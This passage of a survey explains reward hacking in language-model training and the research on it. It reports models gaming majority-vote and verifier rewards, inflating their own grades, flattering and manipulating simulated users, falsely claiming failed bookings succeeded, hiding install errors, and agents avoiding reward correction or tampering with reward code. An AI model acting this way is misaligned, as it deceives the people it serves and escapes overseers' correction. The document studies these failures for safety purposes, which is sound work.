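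Ibarz and colleagues reduced reward hacking by collecting new human comparisons as the agent changed. When a language model grades its own work, the grader changes too, but without new human evidence. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a grader that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that Wu and colleagues soon added a step in which the model also grades its own grading. The paper's own method has the model judge each step of a solution, because self-rewarding had worked poorly in mathematics. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) mathematically analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. More likely answers get a higher reward, so training makes them even more likely, whether or not they are right.

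### Rewarding the commonest answer

In mathematics, a model can grade itself by majority vote. It answers the same question several times, and the system treats the most common final answer as correct. Each matching answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

Take the question "A coat costs £80 after a 20 per cent discount. What did it cost before?" The answer is £100, but a common mistake is to add 20 per cent to £80, which gives £96. Suppose a model answers ten times:

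| Answer | Times given | Reward by vote | Reward by true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| £96 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| £100 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| £64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Training subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward. Under the vote, the average is 0.5, so each £96 answer gets a signal of +0.5 and each £100 answer gets −0.5. If the rewards were based on the true answer, the average would be 0.3 and each £100 answer would get +0.7. Training on the vote therefore makes the right answer less likely. If the model later answers £96 nine times out of ten, its average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, while its accuracy has fallen from 30 per cent to at most 10. Once all ten answers agree, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing more from the question and keeps making the mistake.

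*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this. When training maximises the majority-vote reward, the probability of the answer that was most common at the start approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

If the model had answered £100 five times and £96 three times, the vote would have rewarded the same answers as a check against the true solution. Voting works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the correct answer usually wins the vote when the mistakes are all different, but not when half of the model's answers share one mistake.

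### Early gains and collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. The model answered each problem 32 times. The researchers trained it separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets.

At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. With the hardest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose just as quickly. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

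After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent words and the number 1 as its final answer. The reward had jumped as accuracy fell. This goes further than the coat example, where the model becomes sure of a different answer for each question. A model that gives the same answer to everything gets a unanimous vote and a reward of 1 every time, so no policy can score higher. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. Training on MATH, one of the easier sets, caused a collapse after more than two passes through the data.

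Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, to find when accuracy peaked. This worked well for the other test sets too.
- **Fixing the votes in advance.** The original model voted once on every problem, and these votes served as the answers throughout training. The results were about as good as the best from changing votes, and training was much more stable.
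- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the data. Picking the problems on which the original model agreed most with itself also worked, and this requires no known answers. The reward soon reached about 0.9, so there was little left to gain from hacking, and the researchers think that collapse could still occur with longer training.

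In the Atari experiments, a frozen reward model overrated unfamiliar behaviour, but here freezing the votes prevented collapse. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the stored one, so a model that always answers 1 gets no reward on any problem where the stored answer is different. But wrong votes are never corrected, so the model still trains on the mistakes its original version made most often.

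In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of several models and subjects, majority-vote training usually failed if it ran long enough. On science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward rose sharply, and then the model got worse. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward increased. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, already specialised in mathematics, remained stable.

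The study also tested a reward for self-certainty, which is higher when the model's predictions for each word are further from giving every possible word the same probability. This reward worked less well than voting, and even the specialised model collapsed after about 200 steps. The models were small, so the failures may not carry over to much larger ones. But the results fit the coat example, since a model's most common answer is more often right when the model is already good at the subject.

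Language models can be trained using the majority vote among their own answers as the reward, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says that when this works "remains unsettled". The paper notes that some gains may come from rewards unrelated to correctness or from test problems the model had already seen. A rise in accuracy after this training is therefore not enough to show that the model learned from the votes.

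Collapse during mathematics training can also be hard to notice from a model's performance on other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after such a collapse. Models trained on their own certainty got worse at programming and general knowledge, but models trained on majority vote performed about as well on those tasks as before. Their written reasoning stayed largely orderly, unlike the incoherent output after training on DAPO.

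### Higher scores without training

A grader can also become too generous when no weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays. The same model played author and judge, using different prompts. The judge gave scores and advice, and the author rewrote the essay, for five rounds. Separately, human annotators with a background in the humanities graded the essays by the same rubric, three per essay, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay.

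With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which improved little after the early edits and fell at the end. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without showing it the earlier versions or advice, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. The researchers suggest that the author and judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model graded much more accurately without the conversation. When the conversation shows the author following the judge's advice, the judge may give a higher score whether or not the essay improved.

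Three conditions made the inflation worse:

- The author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant.
- The history they shared was longer, with three earlier rounds instead of one.
- The model was weaker. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores for its later essays rose as well.

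With only 23 essays, a gap that isn't statistically significant could still be real. The study also compared only two models, both now old, so it is weak evidence that stronger models avoid the problem. A simple precaution is to have a new judge score only the final version, without seeing how the author produced it.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can miss faults that appear only during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote the rubric as the model learned. The model, also called DR Tulu, is an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations.

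Each question has its own list of criteria. A judge gives an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the reward is

S = Σ wₖ jₖ / (sum of the positive weights),

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and jₖ is the judge's verdict. Criteria for faults have negative weights. Suppose an answer fully meets one criterion, half meets another and clearly has one fault, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. Its reward is (1 + 0.5 − 1)/2, or 0.25. Without the criterion for the fault, it would be 0.75.

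Before training, a language model writes criteria for grading answers based on a web search, and these stay in use throughout training. During training, the agent answers each question several times. The language model compares these answers, the sources the agent found and the existing criteria, then adds criteria for new strengths, such as a relevant fact that only one answer found, and new faults, such as copying a source word for word to improve the citation score. The system discards new criteria that give every answer the same score and keeps those on which the answers' scores differ most.

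This is meant to counter reward hacking by penalising an exploit soon after it appears. The criteria also draw on information that the agent didn't have when it wrote any one answer. That fits the essay experiment, in which scores were most inflated when the author and judge saw the same history.

In the clearest example, a small test, the model trained on a single request for a survey paper. The rubric initially had one criterion, that the paper mention a certain earlier work. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, which this criterion did not penalise. When the rubric could change, it gained a criterion against such code, which appeared in fewer answers as training went on.

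In the larger experiments, removing the changing criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened during training. Both versions did better than a model trained with random rewards, so the gains did not come just from further training. But Shao and colleagues did not measure how often the agent hacked its reward in these runs. The run with the highest training reward wasn't always the best on the benchmarks, and they suspect that models may learn the preferences of the judge used in training.

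The main version used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write the criteria and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In a version closer to self-grading, Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, did both. After 1,000 training steps, the average score had risen by 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B and by 5.7 with the GPT models. But the Qwen3-8B grader was a fixed copy, so its grading could not become more lenient as the agent changed.

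The method can miss a fault that all the answers share. A criterion against this fault would give every answer the same score, so the system would discard the criterion. Discarding it doesn't affect learning at that moment, because the agent learns only from differences between its answers. But the changing criteria can't correct the fault until at least one answer avoids it, just as a majority vote can't correct a mistake that every answer contains.

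### A fixed program as grader

A program that checks answers against known facts applies the same standard throughout training, and a model can't satisfy it just by agreeing with itself. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a program is enough. Each task lists several trains, with a description and direction for each. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". People can write the same rule in many ways, so the program only checks whether a rule gives the right direction for every train in the task.

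A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed after the renaming. In the table, which shows some results for 1,000 tasks, "solved" means the answer passed with the new names.

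| Model | Solved | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 80% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 55% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 39% | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 45% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0 |

Most shortcuts occurred on harder tasks. Some were disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has any of these named cars." With more reasoning effort, which lets a model write more before it answers, GPT-5 mini solved more tasks but also took more shortcuts.

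Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning that uses programs as graders, because no model trained without it took any. But Olmo-3 32B had this training and took none, and they could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. They got better evidence by training two copies of a smaller Olmo model that differed only in which check supplied the reward. When the ordinary check supplied it, the rewards under the two checks began to diverge after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. The gap stayed close to zero in the copy trained with the renaming check.

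External checking prevents the kind of collapse that majority voting allows, because a model that gives the same answer to every task fails most of them. But the checking program may still leave out something people want, just as Eureka's fitness score for pouring water did not account for the water.

A fixed check is easier to repair than a grader that changes with the agent, because its loopholes stay the same until someone finds and closes them. The renaming check may have loopholes too. A model could describe each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of all its cars and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting rule would contain no names, so it would pass both checks as long as no westbound train matched a description, and comparing the two rewards would not reveal the problem. To prevent this, the program would also have to limit the length of the rule.

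## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Most requests to a chatbot, unlike logic puzzles, have no stored answer that a program can check the reply against. Users can grade the replies instead, and many do by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings cost the company almost nothing and cover whatever people ask about. But training on them can make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear even when this is false or bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was sycophantic, four days after starting to release it.

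### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

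OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

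The honest reply loses its lead when w reaches one third. If two changes each added 0.2 to w, the honest reply would stay ahead with either change alone, but the flattering reply would be ahead with both. This fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually.

Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions. The small share of users who received it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

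The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it partly measured the same approval the update was trained on. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate agreeable replies too highly, that error raises both the training reward and the test result.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

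OpenAI is an authoritative source for these dates, the added signal and the test results, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, said without qualification that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer account, published later the same week, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that several changes may each have contributed, and says that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI adds that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

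Learned rewards also can't explain all sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured it in 13 versions of open models, from base models, trained only to predict text, to finished assistants. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with further training. That training starts with imitating example answers, so even this habit may not come from a preference reward. The base model could explain why GPT-4o had some sycophancy to amplify, but hardly why one update made it so much worse.

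### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings by making them the main thing the model trained on. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method learns directly from single replies marked good or bad, so the results can't be attributed to a separate reward model.

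They built four environments:

- **Therapy talk.** Users describe a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and like replies that support it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking assistance.** A booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Action advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. If they do it, they have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
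- **Political questions.** Users reveal their opinions in the way they ask. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

Before this training, the model had behaved almost entirely well, except in some cases of action advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

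In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, could be swayed into rating harmful replies highly. The rest, described as independent, gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

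The reward favours treating the two groups of users differently. Suppose gameable users approve only of encouragement and the others approve only of good advice. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, giving everyone good advice earns an average reward of 0.98, giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02, and giving each group what it approves of earns 1. Targeting adds little to the average, but nothing in the reward discourages it. The user descriptions made the groups easy to distinguish, although the result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. The 2 per cent figure was set for the experiment and is not an estimate of how many real users are gameable. Two per cent of the 500 million people who OpenAI said were using ChatGPT each week in 2025 would be 10 million.

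Two sets of countermeasures had mixed results. The first added standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75 per cent of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the trained models scored better on public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also used vetoed replies as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot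 from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This is harder to detect than a lie that users discover when they turn up without a ticket, because users who stay at home may never learn that the tool had failed.

Two public sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often found no difference between the manipulative models and the original. They found none when only 2 per cent of the users in training were gameable. General tests include few or no users who trigger the manipulation. The model's written reasoning was not much help in detecting it either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

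All the users in the study were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. The study therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns.

### Becoming convincing and becoming correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' work on two tasks, chosen because they had known answers, to separate approval from correctness. In the first task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In the second, it writes a program to solve a problem. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and could consult the passage.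 Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests.

Training did not use these people's verdicts. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on earlier human judgements of similar arguments (the "specific" reward) or on general preferences between chatbot replies. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly judge programs by writing two or three simple tests.

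| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so their errors did not come from a lack of effort. After training, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. Their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of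 tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program, yet the evaluator's own tests exposed only the original program's fault.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So reinforcement learning could improve the models if the reward measured the right thing.

But the experiment may be weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who had also led the study with simulated users, examined the experiment's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model never saw the passages. In their rerun with the general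 reward, the language model could learn which arguments sounded good but had no way to learn which answers were right, and it gave the same letter as its answer about 98 per cent of the time.

When the researchers gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. With the new model but the passages still cut short, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They had the resources to test only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

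Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. Hiding the passage is a reasonable way to model weak supervision, but the original paper did not mention this choice and presented its setup as standard practice. The results are best read as showing what happens when neither the model nor its grader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

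### What the rater cannot see

In all these cases, approval is a proxy reward from people who see only part of what matters. The booking assistant's user does not see the failed booking, the evaluators could not check a long passage in three minutes, and a ChatGPT user sees a supportive reply but not the results of following it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this does to training. They assume that raters know what they want, estimate how well the agent did from what they can see, and prefer whichever run has the higher estimate. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best. Suppose this differs from the behaviour that is truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best. Then Lang and colleagues prove that the learned behaviour must do at least one of two things:

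- it makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best behaviour, which they call deceptive inflation
- it does worse than the best behaviour while making raters underestimate it less, which they call overjustification.

The proof assumes that a given situation always looks the same to the rater. It holds even with unlimited comparisons, so collecting more ratings would not help.

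Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are invented. An installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. The person reads only a log, which reports every success. If the log is empty, the person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it did not try, so an empty log seems worth −0.6.

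| Agent's choice | True average | Average as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Do not install | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on the person's choices teaches the agent to hide errors, although showing them is better. The training would stop teaching this only if the person suspected a hidden failure more than five times in six. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. An agent might also engage in overjustification, filling the log with details the person would rather not read, because a silent success could look like no attempt.

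The theorem does not cover every kind of sycophancy. Users in the therapy environment saw the whole reply and approved of it because they wanted encouragement. Showing them more of what the chatbot did would not change their ratings, although it would in the booking case.

### Better feedback

Despite these failures, OpenAI describes its thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But training on ratings can still reinforce the wrong behavior. In the booking environment, users who heard about the error tended to give a bad rating. The booking had in fact failed, but the chatbot learned to stop mentioning failures. It may be safer to use a thumbs-down as a reason for someone to inspect the conversation than as a reward.

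Feedback can also be collected later, when people know more about the outcome. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if bad advice soon becomes obvious. But the action-advice users rated the chatbot after acting on its advice, and they still rewarded harm because the early experience was pleasant. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. Harm did not increase significantly, but training was unstable, and they expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective. A longer delay also gives the agent more chances to influence the person who will rate it.

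The evidence for better-informed feedback is stronger. Lang and colleagues changed the reward-learning method to account for what a simulated person could see and believed. In four small tests, the standard method never found the best policy, while the adjusted method found it three times, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Using the adjusted method requires knowing what the person believes, which is rarely possible outside a toy example. Even with that knowledge, parts of the reward can remain uncertain however many comparisons people make. Lang and colleagues mention a more practical option, combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who see everything.

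### Testing for sycophancy

Developers can also test for sycophancy before release, and OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it was adding such tests to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. *SycoBench-600* (2026) offers 600 multiple-choice questions and tests whether a chatbot changes its answers when the user expresses doubt, appeals to authority or suggests a wrong answer. It also measures whether the chatbot accepts correct suggestions, because otherwise one that never changed its answers would look ideal. The seven assistants tested varied widely, and those that changed their answers more readily did not necessarily change the right ones.

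Sycophancy is harder to test for in personal advice because there is often no correct answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues created a benchmark called ELEPHANT for "social" sycophancy, which means protecting a person's self-image too much, and found high rates of it in all 11 models they tested. But both kinds of test could miss a model that behaves badly only with a small group of users. To detect such behavior, a developer would have to examine conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't see.

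Measurements published in 2026 do not show that newer models are generally less sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model gave more considerations for the user's view than against it. Since 2024, newer models have been slightly more sycophantic on average, but the trend is so small that it could be due to chance. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0, which is not significantly different from the score for 2.0.

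Anthropic reports a clearer gain in conversations about relationships, where Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 after the company added training data on relationship guidance. The model also improved in other areas. Willison (2026) quotes the rates from the same study, which used a sample of real conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where people sought personal guidance, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the classifier had to judge whether Claude's praise was deserved. In a conversation about a quarrel, the classifier would usually have only the user's side.

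## Agents that can influence the reward they learn

A chatbot that talks users into approving of bad advice also changes the ratings that later training will use as its reward. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed the general case, in which an agent learns its reward function while acting on it. Such an agent can get more reward by doing better at its task or by steering the learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

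### Two jobs

In an invented example, an agent has to arrange a job for someone. The person is equally likely to want job A, worth 10 to them if they want it, or job B, worth 4 if they want it. The job they don't want is worth 0. The agent can ask which job the person wants, and the answer becomes its reward function. It can also steer the person into answering "A" regardless of which job they want, which reduces the agent's reward by 2.

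If the agent asks honestly, it earns 10 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 7. If it steers, the answer is always A, so it arranges job A and earns 10 − 2 = 8. But only half of these people wanted job A, so steering is worth 5 − 2 = 3 under the intended objective. The agent could also arrange job A without asking, in which case its reward is the average of the two candidates.

| Choice | Value by the learned reward | Value by the intended objective |
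|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly | 7 | 7 |
| Arrange job A without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Steer the answer to A | 8 | 3 |

Steering scores highest on the learned reward and lowest on the intended objective. The agent gains reward by steering whenever the penalty for doing so is less than 3. It can choose to steer without being mistaken about anything. It may have enough information to predict that a steered answer reveals nothing about the person's wishes, but its reward depends on the answer, not on those wishes.

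### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues define a reward-learning process as a rule that takes the complete history h of an agent's actions and observations and assigns a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R. In the job example, if the history contains the answer "A", the rule assigns a probability of 1 to the reward function for job A.

The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history serves only as evidence about those facts. In symbols,

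P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can then affect how much it finds out, but not what there is to find out.

Being unriggable is a weaker condition, which requires only that the expected reward function (the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The process in the job example is riggable because honest asking leads to an even mix of the two reward functions, while steering leads to the one for job A alone.

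The paper's own example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward. The same learning rule can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
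| They always agree, with either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with either answer equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, each has an even chance of saying "banker", so the child can't push the result in one direction by choosing whom to ask. But if they disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career, so no fact about the world determines which reward is right.

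Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The same behaviour is optimal under both processes. This equivalence offers limited reassurance, because the uninfluenceable process may use strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

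An agent can have a reason to manipulate its reward even when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, whether or not it swaps. The agent will swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

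### Worse under every candidate reward

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother always says banker, the father always says doctor, and asking the mother loses the agent 1 point under both reward functions. Asking the mother is worth 9 under the banker reward and 0 under the doctor reward, while asking the father is worth 10 and 1. But the agent judges each option by the reward function it would learn from that parent, so it compares 9 for the mother with 1 for the father and asks the mother.

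Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it, and that for every riggable process, the candidate reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does. The agent that steers in the job example does it too, because whichever job the person wants, steering and then arranging job A is worth 2 points less than arranging job A without asking.

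In a small grid world, the researchers also trained an agent that avoided asking either parent. Both would have said doctor, which would have given the agent little reward. As long as it asked neither, its reward stayed an even mix of the doctor and banker rewards, so it went straight for the banker's money. This scored 4.9 under its own reward and −0.1 under the doctor reward.

They propose using the reward that the agent *would* have learned under a fixed default policy. To explain this, they compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent can't change it. If someone will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward instead. If the instruction refers to what would have been written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by it. In the job example, if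 the default is to ask an honest question, a steered answer would be worth only 3 to the agent, so it would ask honestly.

When the parents answered independently in the grid world, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It earned 5.2 by its own reward, but only 2.45 if the mother's answer was the right one. An agent whose default was to ask the mother earned 5.0 on that measure.

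The repair requires a good default policy and a way to predict what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward because correcting a reward after seeing the behavior it produces is the main remedy for misspecification in Text2Reward and in training on human comparisons.

### Tampering with the reward, the feedback and the inputs

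An agent might also interfere with the machinery that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish several forms of this. For the toy cart that earns 1 for reaching square 4, they would look like this:

- **Tampering with the reward function.** The cart overwrites its reward code so that every square earns 1.
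- **Tampering with the feedback.** A person updates the code from time to time, and the cart misleads them into rewarding square 0.
- **Tampering with the inputs.** The code stays the same, but the cart alters its position sensor to read 4.

Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a kind of reward function tampering because both change the reward function. An agent that drives in loops to collect shaping rewards is not tampering, since the code, the feedback and the sensor all work as designed.

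Researchers analyse an agent's incentives with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The existence of such a path doesn't prove that the agent will use it.

In the main example, an agent in a grid world should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can correct this by visiting the user. It can also change the reward for rocks or diamonds directly by stepping on one of two special squares. An agent that maximises total reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

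One remedy is for the agent to evaluate every plan by its current reward function, so that it gains no reward from a future change to the function. But if the agent takes into account that its later actions will follow the later reward function, it has a reason to protect the current one, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, it neither avoids nor seeks a correction, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected it.

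To counter input tampering, designers can base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the latest sensor reading. A cart that has altered its sensor would still have a record of doing so. This remedy works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that none of these remedies corrects a wrong reward function.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a very simple form of tampering. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, wrote an answer and then graded it between 0 and 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external check.

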